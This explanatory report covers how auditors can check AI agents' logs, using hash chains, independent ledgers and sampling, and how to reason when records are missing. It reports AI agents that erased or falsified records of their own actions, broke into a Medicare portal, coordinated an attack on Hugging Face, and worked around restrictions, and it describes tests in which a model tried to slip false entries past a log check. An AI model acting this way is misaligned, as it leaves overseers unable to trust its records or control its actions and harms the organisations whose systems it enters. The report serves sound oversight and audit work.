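4. **An outside checkpoint** exposes the company's own rewriting. At noon the company sends the latest code, 370, to someone it doesn't control, such as the auditor or a public timestamping service. If the company later produces a chain that had reached 870 by noon, the codes won't match. A checkpoint also exposes the removal of entry 3, which would leave a valid chain ending in 930.

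A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the company sent it. A company that sends one checkpoint a day has up to a day to rewrite new entries undetected, so the interval should be shorter than the time anyone would need to notice a problem and cover it up. For a payment agent, that could mean a checkpoint every few minutes.

### Why no seal can reveal an event that nobody logged

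Suppose the agent also paid £900 to Dogwood that morning without approval and never logged it. The log still has three entries with the codes 440, 930 and 370. The signature is valid and the noon checkpoint matches. An auditor who has only these records can't tell whether the agent made three payments or four.

Zhao turns this observation into a proof, which rests on several assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action but never records one that it did not take.
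- An independent writer, such as the bank, accurately records what passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records.
- The auditor reaches a verdict from the records alone, by a rule that is never wrong. The rule gives "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false.

The claim is that a person approved every payment. The proof then takes four steps:

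1. In one possible history, the agent made three payments, a person approved each, and the claim is true.
2. In another, the agent made the same three payments and also the unapproved £900 payment that it never logged. The claim is false.
3. The auditor has identical records in both histories, so the rule must give the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong if there were four payments, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were three. The verdict has to be "undecidable".

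Seals make no difference, because the software calculates them from the entries, which are the same in both histories. This also holds for a log with 40,000 entries.

The proof assumes that the audited party never invents entries. This favours the log, since software can write false entries too. Dropping the assumption wouldn't make the log more reliable, because both histories would still be possible. The proof also assumes that the agent can act without leaving a trace in any record the auditor reads. If the auditor also has the bank's list of payments, and the agent can pay only through that bank, the £900 appears on the list and the auditor can tell the two histories apart.

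An auditor could object that the proof demands certainty, when even reasonable assurance allows a small risk of error. An auditor who has studied the logging software and tried hard to make it skip an entry does have some evidence that the log is complete. The strength of that evidence depends on how often ordinary logging software drops events, and at least one widely used program drops them regularly.

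### Comparing the log with an independent record

Bookkeepers solved this problem long before computers by comparing the cash book with the bank statement. The comparison has to run in both directions. Checking each payment on the bank statement against the agent's log finds payments the agent made but didn't log, which tests completeness. Checking each log entry against the bank statement finds entries for payments that never happened, which tests what accountants call occurrence. An auditor who only checks log entries against the bank statement can miss unlogged payments such as the £900.

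A mismatch doesn't always mean that the agent misbehaved. In Zhao's invented firm, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. The auditor can report the gap but can't blame the agent until another record identifies the sender. The firm could have avoided this uncertainty by having the gateway record which program sent each email, or by giving the agent an account that nobody else could use.

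Both records also need a common identifier, such as a payment number. Without one, the auditor can't tell apart two payments of £80 to Cedar on the same day, and a missing entry could go unnoticed. Some differences have an innocent explanation, such as a date that differs because the bank recorded the payment just after midnight. The auditor should write down which differences to accept before comparing the records, to avoid explaining away the ones they find.

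How independent a record is depends on whose claim the auditor is checking. Zhao counts a mail gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it. That is reasonable for a claim about the agent. But the firm controls the gateway, so an outside auditor checking the firm's own claim should prefer a statement that comes directly from the bank. A dashboard that gets its figures from the agent's log isn't independent at all.

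An independent record covers only the actions that pass through it. If the invoice agent can pay by bank transfer and by company card, the auditor needs both the bank statement and the card statement. A list of the agent's tools and permissions is the best starting point, because the auditor can ask who else would have a record of each kind of action it allows.

If both records are available as data, software can compare every entry in seconds. Sometimes the matching takes manual work, such as reading scanned invoices, so the auditor has to check a sample instead. If 1% of the payments on the bank's list are missing from the agent's log, a random sample of 300 payments from the list has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing payment, because the chance that all 300 are in the log is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

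The same sample is much less likely to catch rare omissions. If 0.1% of the payments are missing, 300 picks have only a 26% chance of finding one. If the agent hid a single payment out of 40,000, the chance is 0.75%. A clean sample therefore supports a claim like "we are 95% confident that the log is missing no more than about 1% of payments". Up to about 400 payments could still be missing. An auditor worried about concealment should trace every large payment and use the random sample only for the rest.

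### How often seals and readers fail: the Hearsay study

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on real agent software and reached much the same conclusion as Zhao. They studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent by passing messages between the model and its tools. The harness usually also writes the record of what happened.

AI models examined the source code of sixteen harnesses and had to quote the code behind each verdict. None of the harnesses kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log that the harness itself wrote, and the other thirteen had no such log. Models from two companies agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. On the remaining one, one company's model gave partial credit and the other's gave none. No human rechecked the verdicts. Most of the harnesses were for coding, and all had public source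 code, so a bank's private payment agent might keep better records.

The researchers then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28, as the theory predicts, because nobody had changed the records since the harness wrote them.

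Some records were wrong even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call (a request to use a tool) at a time. If the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of all 365 unaltered records that the researchers checked, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. An honest company using this software could sign and publish an incomplete log without knowing it.

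Dai and colleagues also tested whether careful readers would notice a false record. They altered one item in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original versions to AI models and to a panel of 20 people, three of whom read each version.

| Reader | Altered records noticed | Clean records wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
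| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate comes with many false alarms that an auditor would have to follow up. Suppose a company has 1,000 records and someone has altered 50. At the rates in the table, Gemini would flag about 440 records, of which only 43 were altered. Claude would flag about 72 and miss half of the altered ones.

The alterations were subtle, and even a strong AI model that had the originals for comparison identified them no better than chance. People might do better against cruder alterations. The readers were volunteers who knew the researchers. Experienced auditors might also do better, though they can't notice an omission that leaves no trace in the text.

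When asked outright whether a record was faithful, Claude and DeepSeek did no better at spotting missing replies. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Both flagged more of the 14 records with an invented sentence. Claude flagged all of them and DeepSeek flagged 11.

Given the record of a run, the same models identified the fault in the agent's task in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. But they overrated their evidence. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and label those that rested on something besides the agent's own words. The share of quotations given this label was too high by 18 percentage points for Claude, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations didn't appear in the material.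 An auditor who uses AI to read logs can treat its answers as leads, but should look up every passage it quotes and find out who wrote it.

### What an outside ledger caught

To fix this, the researchers added a second record, which they called a ledger. Software outside the harness logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. A mechanical check then compared the harness's record with the ledger in both directions.

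| Test | False or altered records caught | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records that the harness falsified as it wrote them | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Altered records, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| New records in five formats, without the originals | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the exceptions set beforehand |
| New records from another company's model, with all rules set beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

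The last row is the most convincing because the researchers fixed every rule before its records existed. In that test, the check also correctly flagged SWE-agent records that lacked tool calls. In the test before it, the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading the records, which brought the false alarms down from 37 to 1. Most of the 37 arose because the ledger's message log lacked the run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model. An auditor setting up such a comparison should expect a trial period with many false alarms, and shouldn't count results from that period.

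Dai and colleagues then gave an AI model the checking rules and the ledger and had it try to add 100 false items undetected over two rounds. The original check missed 35. A stricter version, which the researchers repaired after the first round, caught all 50 false items in the second, though it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. Anyone using such a check should keep testing it this way, since a determined insider would also learn the rules.

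A harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, the harness reported a failed software test as passed to both the model and the record, so the ledger's copy of their messages contained the same false result. The ledger had separately logged how each program ended, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs. For an invoice agent, the equivalent would be having the bank's own list of payments as well as a copy of what the agent told the model about them.

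The ledger's owner could falsify it too. To test for this, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. An auditor may be able to do the same for a company that rents its model, if the provider keeps copies and the contract lets the auditor see them. If a developer runs its own model, no outside provider has copies to compare with the ledger.

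All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, on five harnesses. In the test with another company's model, the researchers also blocked every network route except the one through the logging software. A real company's agent may use dozens of outside services, so closing every unlogged route would take more work than it did in the laboratory. The comparison itself took only about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format, so programming effort is not a good reason to skip it.

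### What logging costs in time

A company can place a program between the agent and its tools to log each action as it happens. If the program also blocks any action it can't log, a logging failure won't leave a gap in the records.

Nian and colleagues report the delay from one such program, Aegis, which checks each action against the company's policies and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. These figures include the policy check, so logging alone should take less time. For an agent that takes 200 actions, the delays would total less than two seconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply once.

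False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test set but also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. At that rate, a company with 40,000 payments a month would have about 480 wrongly held up. A company that wants only a record can log every action without blocking any, but it would lose the protection.

Aegis's record is independent only if someone other than the audited party controls the program. If the team that runs the agent also runs Aegis, the team could switch Aegis off for an hour, and the auditor would need the bank's list to notice.

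### What hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs could add

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which software a computer is running. A chip calculates a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key installed at the factory. The auditor compares this hash with that of the version they reviewed. A match could show that the company ran the approved logging software and the documented model. The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know that no other computer was running the agent.

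Attestation can't show that the approved software logs everything. SWE-agent dropped tool calls from its logs while running exactly as released, so an attestation would have confirmed that the company was using the genuine program without revealing the fault.

Attestation slows computing only modestly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries on chips running in a protected mode that supports attestation. A company would also have to pay for suitable chips and for engineers to set them up.

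A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The company could publish a hash of its model's weights and later prove that a particular answer came from that model. It could also prove that every entry in a confidential payment log has an approver who differs from the requester, without naming either. This proof would cover only the entries in the log, so it would still be valid if a payment had never been logged.

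Proofs about large models are slow to produce. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, a single machine would take more than a year to prove 40,000 payments, assuming one run of the model per payment. A random sample of 300 would take about three days, which is feasible for an audit. Newer methods may well be faster, but frontier models are much larger.

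For most audits of deployed agents, an existing record such as a bank statement would be better evidence that a log is complete than either technology. Attestation makes more sense for a frontier developer, because an auditor may have no other way to check which model is running on thousands of chips.

### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

Independent records create a second copy of information that may be sensitive. An email gateway's log shows who wrote to whom, and an approval log shows how quickly each employee works. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to apply the auditor's decision rule, with limits on access and retention. To check whether a person approved an attachment, for example, the gateway can store the attachment's hash instead of its contents. Short or predictable data needs to be hashed with a secret key, because otherwise someone could recover a phone number,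 for instance, by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

Privacy law may also require a company to delete personal data that a hash chain covers. Deleting an entry would normally break the chain, but the company can avoid this by storing the personal data separately and putting only its hash in the chain. After deletion, the auditor can still check that nobody has changed the rest of the log, but can no longer read the deleted part. The company should therefore agree with the auditor on when it may delete data that a claim depends on.

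Storage is a weaker objection for text. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. Their own version took 2.78 times as much, partly because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the researchers kept each copy. If each of 40,000 monthly payments needs 5 kilobytes, six months of records take up 1.2 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Video and sensor data can be far larger, so the ISO/IEC draft lets a company vary how often it logs them, such as more often during a cyberattack. An auditor should then check that the company considered the claim when it chose the normal frequency.

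Trade secrets matter most when the ledger holds every message to and from the model, including the company's instructions and its customers' documents. To avoid handing all of this over, the company can first give the auditor a hash of every entry. The auditor then picks 300 entries at random, and the company reveals only those, on its own premises if necessary. In a ledger of 40,000 entries, that is less than 1%. Because the auditor already has the hashes, the company can't rewrite an entry after learning that it is in the sample.

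This method protects the entries the auditor doesn't select, but it doesn't establish that the ledger is complete. To check completeness, the auditor would pick another 300 events from a record the company doesn't control, such as the bank's list, and ask for the matching entries. If the company won't reveal those entries, the auditor has to treat them as withheld.

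## What an audit can establish when records are missing

Suppose the auditor of the invoice agent finds that part of March's approval log is missing. The gap doesn't prove whether anyone approved those payments. The conclusions the auditor can draw depend on why the records are missing, which other records survive, and whether anyone outside the company knows how many records there should be.

### Five kinds of missing record

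| Kind | Example | What the auditor may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Never made | The software had no field for the approver's name | Nothing about the approvals, but the company couldn't have checked its own rule from this log |
| Lost | A storage migration destroyed an hour of the log | Nothing about the approvals, if the explanation holds up |
| Deleted | Someone removed the March entries | Nothing, if a routine schedule required it; possible concealment, if the deletion was selective or came after the company expected an audit |
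| Withheld | The company has the entries but won't show them | The company prefers an inconclusive report to disclosure, perhaps for a lawful reason |
| Redacted | The company blacked out the approvers' names | It depends on whether the auditor read the full version |

A missing entry proves that an event didn't happen only if the event would certainly have left an entry. For example, if a log contains every approval, a missing entry shows that the approval wasn't given.

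Numbered log entries help an auditor tell whether a missing record was lost or never made. If a log jumps from entry 4,117 to entry 4,131, the thirteen entries in between probably existed and were later lost, whereas an event that the software never recorded leaves no gap in the numbers. Nian and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with steps such as approvals, where a missing entry may mean that the step never took place or that nobody recorded it. Software that logged the start and end of every step might remove the doubt, but they consider this an open problem.

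A company that blames a storage migration for a missing log should be able to say when the migration happened and name other files that were lost with it. If everything else on the same disk survived, the auditor should ask whether someone deleted the log. Routine deletion after six months isn't suspicious, and the EU's rules will generally allow it. The auditor does have good reason for suspicion if the company deleted March's log a week after hiring the auditor but kept February's and April's. Even then, the auditor can't say which March payments lacked approval.

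Records may be missing because an AI system, rather than the company, deleted them. In *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, Smalley (2026) reports that outside investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents had erased records of their own activity.

If a company withholds records to protect staff or customers, the auditor can offer to read them on the company's premises or let a third party read them. If the company refuses every such arrangement, the auditor has grounds for suspicion but no evidence about any particular payment.

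The effect of redactions on an audit depends on whether the auditor saw the full text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, quotes only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning because OpenAI set that limit. METR had read far more, so the limit didn't weaken its conclusions, though readers have to trust its paraphrases. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. If the auditor receives only the redacted version, the blacked-out parts are withheld records.

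### The email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao considers the March email claim under five states of evidence, using records invented for teaching. The claim is that a person approved a permission for every external email with an attachment before the agent sent it.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's settings. They allow the agent to email any address, although its task involves one outside law firm, and they include an approval step. The auditor can report that the agent has wider permissions than it seems to need. But the settings don't show what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true.

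State B adds records of one email, labelled tx-19. At 10:02:11 on 4 March the authorization server recorded that a user called Alvarez had approved a permission for this recipient and attachment. The agent's log entry from three seconds later refers to that permission. A second after that, the mail gateway delivered an attachment with the same hash to the same recipient. The three records were written separately and match, so this email met the policy. To support the whole claim, the auditor would need the same match for every other delivery in March.

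In State C, the agent emailed a document to a press address on 6 March. Its log for this email, tx-23, contains a click on "confirm" in the chat window under Alvarez's account, but no permission. The gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a permission, and it contains none, so the email broke the policy and the claim is contradicted. Alvarez may well have wanted to send the document, but under the policy a click in the chat window doesn't count as approval.

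Tx-23 would make the claim false even if the auditor had matched 1,000 other emails to valid permissions, because the claim covers every email. Without tx-23, those matches would support the claim only if the auditor knew that the agent had sent no other emails. Zhao proves the first point under the assumptions used earlier for unlogged actions. The gateway and the agent's own entry establish that the agent sent the email, and a complete server log would contain any permission for it. So the claim is false in every possible history that fits the records.

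State D looks much like State C. The log entry for another email, tx-31, names no permission and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. But a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour, so a permission may have existed. Zhao says reporting a violation here would be an error. The auditor instead reports that it is undecidable whether the email was permitted, and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

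State E is the mismatch described earlier, with four emails in the gateway's log and three in the agent's signed log. The server has no permission for the fourth email, so if the agent sent it, the agent broke the policy. But a person may have sent it from the same account, and the auditor can't decide between the two without a record of who sent it. Tx-31 is also undecidable, but there the auditor knows who sent the email and needs a record of whether a permission existed.

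If all of this happened in the same March, tx-23 alone is enough to settle the claim, and finding the lost log wouldn't change the verdict. The firm should still fix the gaps by putting an identifier on every email and having the gateway check for a permission before it delivers anything.

### How far missing records can move a percentage

An auditor can still verify claims about percentages when some records are missing, provided the auditor knows how many are missing. Suppose a lender requires a person to review every application its model rejects. The firm that posts the rejection letters counted 10,000 last year. The lender has logs for 9,200 of these rejections, and 46 of the logs show that nobody reviewed the case.

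| What happened in the 800 unlogged cases | Rejections without a review | Share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed all of them | 46 | 0.46% |
| They failed as often as the logged ones (0.5%) | 50 | 0.50% |
| Nobody reviewed any of them | 846 | 8.46% |

If the count and the surviving logs are accurate, the true share must lie between 0.46% and 8.46%, whatever the missing cases contain. This range is enough to confirm or rule out several claims.

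| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A person reviewed every rejection" | Contradicted | 46 known failures |
| "A person reviewed at least 99.9%" | Contradicted | The best possible figure is 99.54% |
| "A person reviewed at least 99%" | Undecidable | The figure is between 91.54% and 99.54% |
| "A person reviewed at least 90%" | Supported | The worst possible figure is 91.54% |
| "We logged every rejection" | Contradicted | 800 have no log |

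Incomplete entries widen the range in the same way as missing ones. If another 300 of the logs didn't show whether anyone had reviewed the case, there would be 1,100 unknown cases, and the top of the range would rise to 11.46%.

The middle figure, 0.5% (46 divided by 9,200), is reliable only if the logs are missing at random, which they rarely are. The lender will probably want to report it because it supports the 99% claim by a comfortable margin. Software tends to drop entries when it is overloaded or, like SWE-agent, when a task takes an unusual course. The outage that stopped the lender's logging might also have stopped the software from sending cases to a reviewer, in which case most of the 800 could have gone unreviewed.

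To test the assumption of random loss, the auditor can compare the 800 cases with the rest on whatever the posting firm recorded. If 790 of the letters went out on one Tuesday afternoon, a single fault probably explains the gap, and the auditor can ask whether the reviewers were working normally that day. If the missing cases are spread over the year but nearly all come from one branch, random loss is hard to believe. The comparison can disprove random loss but not prove it, because the missing cases may differ in some way nobody recorded.

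An auditor can also work out how many of the missing cases would have to lack a review to change the verdict. The 99% claim is false only if more than 54 of the 800 missing cases went without one. That is a failure rate above 6.75%, more than 13 times the rate in the logged cases. A reader who knows what caused the gap can then judge how likely that is.

The best option is to investigate a random sample of the missing cases. Suppose the auditor picks 100 of the 800 and finds a reviewer's signed notes in the paper file for every one. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the 800, or 24 cases, went without a review. That would bring the total number of unreviewed cases to at most 70, or 0.7%, which supports the 99% claim at that level of confidence. If notes turn up for only 60 of the 100, the other 40 are still missing, and the auditor can't replace them with 40 easier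 cases.

All of these figures depend on the independent count. Without it, the auditor has 9,200 logs but doesn't know the total number of rejections. If there were 100,000, the share without a review could be anywhere from 0.05% to 90.8%. A larger total would widen those limits, so the auditor can't give a range without knowing the total. The 46 failures would still contradict the claim that a person reviewed every rejection, but no percentage in the lender's report would be meaningful.

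### What can stand in for a missing record

Other parties' records are usually the best substitute. A bank, mail provider, customer or web archive may have kept a trace of what the agent did. As in State E, such records often show that something happened without showing who did it. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched a web security service's public records and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents. The records put agent activity at least two months earlier than the known incidents, but the researchers could link only some of it to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI.

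Interviews are good for finding out how a process normally worked, why a log is missing and where a copy might be, but they are poor evidence about single events. A manager who approved 600 payments in March won't remember number 118, and has a reason to say it was fine. The auditor should interview people separately and treat what they say as a pointer to other records.

The auditor can also run the system again. A conventional credit model gives the same score whenever it receives the same data, so if the lender kept the right version and the applicant's data, the auditor can recreate a missing score exactly. A rerun can't recreate a person's review, though. An agent built on a language model may act differently each time, and the websites it used may have changed since. If the agent breaks a rule in 30 of 100 reruns, it is plausible that it also broke the rule in the original run, but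 the auditor still doesn't know whether it did.

Reruns can nonetheless help explain behaviour that the records already establish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests, after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real and ran Claude Mythos 5 from there. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. This weakens the explanation that the model acted only because it believed it was in a simulation. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

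Another substitute for missing records is the agents' text itself. It can help when several agents write a report together and someone pastes it into an email or another system, which strips out the record of who wrote what. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several likely choices. In a method called implicit execution tracing, software uses secret keys to make some of those choices slightly more likely, in a different pattern for each agent. An auditor with the keys can later scan the text, find where the pattern changes, and estimate which agent wrote each passage.

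Nian and colleagues report tests with teams of four to six agents. Their method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, and the passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, attribution accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Other methods reached at most 4.2%, so some signal remained. The first accuracy figures are for tokens and the later ones for agents, so they may not be strictly comparable, but nobody should blame an agent, or the company that runs it, based on a method that fails more than three times in four.

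The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, so it can't help with last March unless the company was already using it then. It can't show whether a person approved an action, whether the action complied with a policy, or whether someone altered the log. Nian and colleagues, some of whom developed the method, say it doesn't replace good logging.

### What surviving records settled in three real cases

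On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

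According to that email, the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence" that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

Two weeks later, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, according to *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026). Martin's news service found archived code from the portal that sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login, so the agent might not have needed to break in. The files the agent wrote to the server might have been chart images, which the portal created whenever anyone asked for a chart.

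| Question | Evidence that became public | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Did an OpenAI agent get into the portal? | OpenAI's review; the government's statements | Yes, both sides agree |
| Did it need to break in? | OpenAI's description; archived code; a vulnerability that Services Australia confirmed | Probably, but not without the logs |
| Did it read patient records? | OpenAI found no evidence that it did | Only if OpenAI's records of the run are complete |
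| When did each side know? | Dated emails and text messages | Yes for the government; for OpenAI, only that it knew by 12 August |

Like the settings in State A, the web archive shows what the portal allowed but not what the agent did there. The innocent explanation, routine chart images, wouldn't account for the test file that OpenAI says the agent created and then read back. To settle the question about patient records, an auditor would compare OpenAI's transcript of the run with the portal's server log for that morning, if Services Australia kept it.

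METR had much richer records of the attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI working from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. From these they established the main facts: roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also couldn't explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, and its data didn't include a small part of the agents' communication and activity. OpenAI had excluded earlier incidents from the scope. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, the agents under investigation had succeeded in falsifying parts of the record of what they did. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but an auditor can't assume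 that a transcript is accurate just because the company handed it over unedited.

METR's investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They wrote down what was unclear or incomplete in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts. An auditor who lists the gaps in a draft report may get some of them filled before the final report.

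The third case concerns how much a company can conclude from searching its own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for security incidents and reported three in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

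Checking whether a search finds the four known incidents again is sensible, but four is too few to give a good estimate of how many incidents it misses. A search that misses 30% of incidents would still have a 24% chance of finding all four, and one that misses half would have a 6% chance. Anthropic could get a better estimate by hiding a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

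A month later Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic says the cases identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact, a qualification that rightly allows for cases not yet found. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore can't compare its account with the organisations' own logs, though the government agencies involved can, because Anthropic notified each of them.

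### Wording the conclusion

Financial auditors have long had standard wording for missing evidence, and ISAE 3000 uses much the same categories. The auditor chooses a category based on whether evidence is missing or an error has been found, and on whether the effect is confined or pervasive. An effect is pervasive if it extends to most of what the claim covers, or concerns something fundamental to the reader's understanding of the claim.

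| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor couldn't get the evidence | Qualified conclusion: the claim is correct "except for the possible effects" of the gap | Disclaimer: the auditor expresses no conclusion |
| The auditor found an error | Qualified conclusion: the claim is correct "except for the effects" of the error | Adverse conclusion: the claim is not correct |

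Before using either of the first two, the auditor has to look for other evidence. If a bank statement makes up for a missing log, the auditor can give an ordinary conclusion. If the client caused the gap by restricting access, the auditor may also withdraw from the work where the law allows.

Suppose the email audit is missing only the authorization server's log for one hour in March, and every email outside that hour complied. The auditor could write, "In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the missing server log for 9 March between 14:00 and 15:00, every email met the policy." If the server's log for the whole month were missing, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion, because no email could pass the test.

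It is harder to apply these categories to the lender's claim that a person reviewed at least 99% of rejections. The 800 missing cases are only 8% of the total, which sounds confined. But they could turn a true claim into a false one, and a reader may take "true except for 800 cases" as mild approval. For a claim about a single figure, the auditor should ask whether the missing records could reverse the verdict. Here they could, so the auditor should disclaim and give the range:

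"The lender rejected 10,000 applications. It has records for 9,200 of them, and 46 of those records show no review. We could not determine whether a person reviewed the 800 applications without records. Between 0.46% and 8.46% of rejections therefore lacked a review, and we express no conclusion on whether at least 99% had one."

ISAE 3000 requires a report with a disclaimer to describe known errors as well as the missing evidence, so the lender can't use the 800 unknown cases to keep the 46 failures out of the report. The accounting firms that gave no conclusion on some of Facebook's and TikTok's duties under the Digital Services Act could still have listed any failures they had found.

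Reports that something didn't happen need similar care. "We found no evidence that the agent read patient records" can be honest, but many readers will take it to mean that the agent didn't read them. The group that studied the web security service used better wording in its second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers write that they have "so far identified no instances in these datasets" of agents reaching non-public information. An auditor should add how much of the period the data cover and how likely the search was to find an instance.

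### Should missing records count against the company?

Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing, and whether a missing record should ever count as a violation, but leaves both questions open for discussion.

The argument for counting missing records against a company starts with incentives. A lender that logs all its decisions and finds 46 failures gets a bad report. A competitor that logs nothing gets a disclaimer, which sounds less damaging, and saves the cost of storage. If the competitor faces no other consequence, keeping poor records is the sensible business decision. The company is also the only party that could have kept the records. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) wrote after the Medicare breach, says that developers have the "greatest visibility"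 of what their models do. It recommends that the government consider making them report safety incidents by a deadline.

Treating a gap as a violation, however, would sometimes produce false findings. In State D, a person may have approved the email properly, and an auditor who reported a breach would be accusing someone only because a disk failed. Small companies lose more data by accident than large ones with good backups. A strict rule could also push companies to keep personal data longer than they should, or to invent an approval record when they can't find the real one. When outside access is voluntary, a harsh auditor may not be invited back. METR says that while writing about Hugging Face, it was aware that it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after an incident, and that this concern affected some of its judgements about drafting and redactions.

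When evidence is missing, courts have looked at why. In US federal civil cases, a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, is stricter about withheld evidence. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

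Auditors should keep the verdict separate from the consequences, as Zhao does in State D. The verdict on the email stays undecidable because the evidence doesn't settle it, and the auditor reports the missing log as a separate failure. A law or contract can then penalize that failure. The penalty must be at least as large as the one for the violations the records might have revealed, or a company with something to hide will still benefit from losing the records.

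This works only if someone had a duty to keep the records. Illinois does not require developers to keep logs, so a developer there that never promised to keep them could lose them without penalty.

Even without a change in the law, a customer can ask the lender, before the year begins, to claim that it "can show that a person reviewed at least 99% of rejections". Under this wording, the 800 unlogged cases count against the lender, but nobody has to presume that it broke the rule. The lender can show a review for only 9,154 of the 10,000 rejections, or 91.54%, which contradicts the claim. It knew from the start that it would have to keep the records, and it can still meet the 99% threshold by finding other proof of review for at least 746 of the 800.
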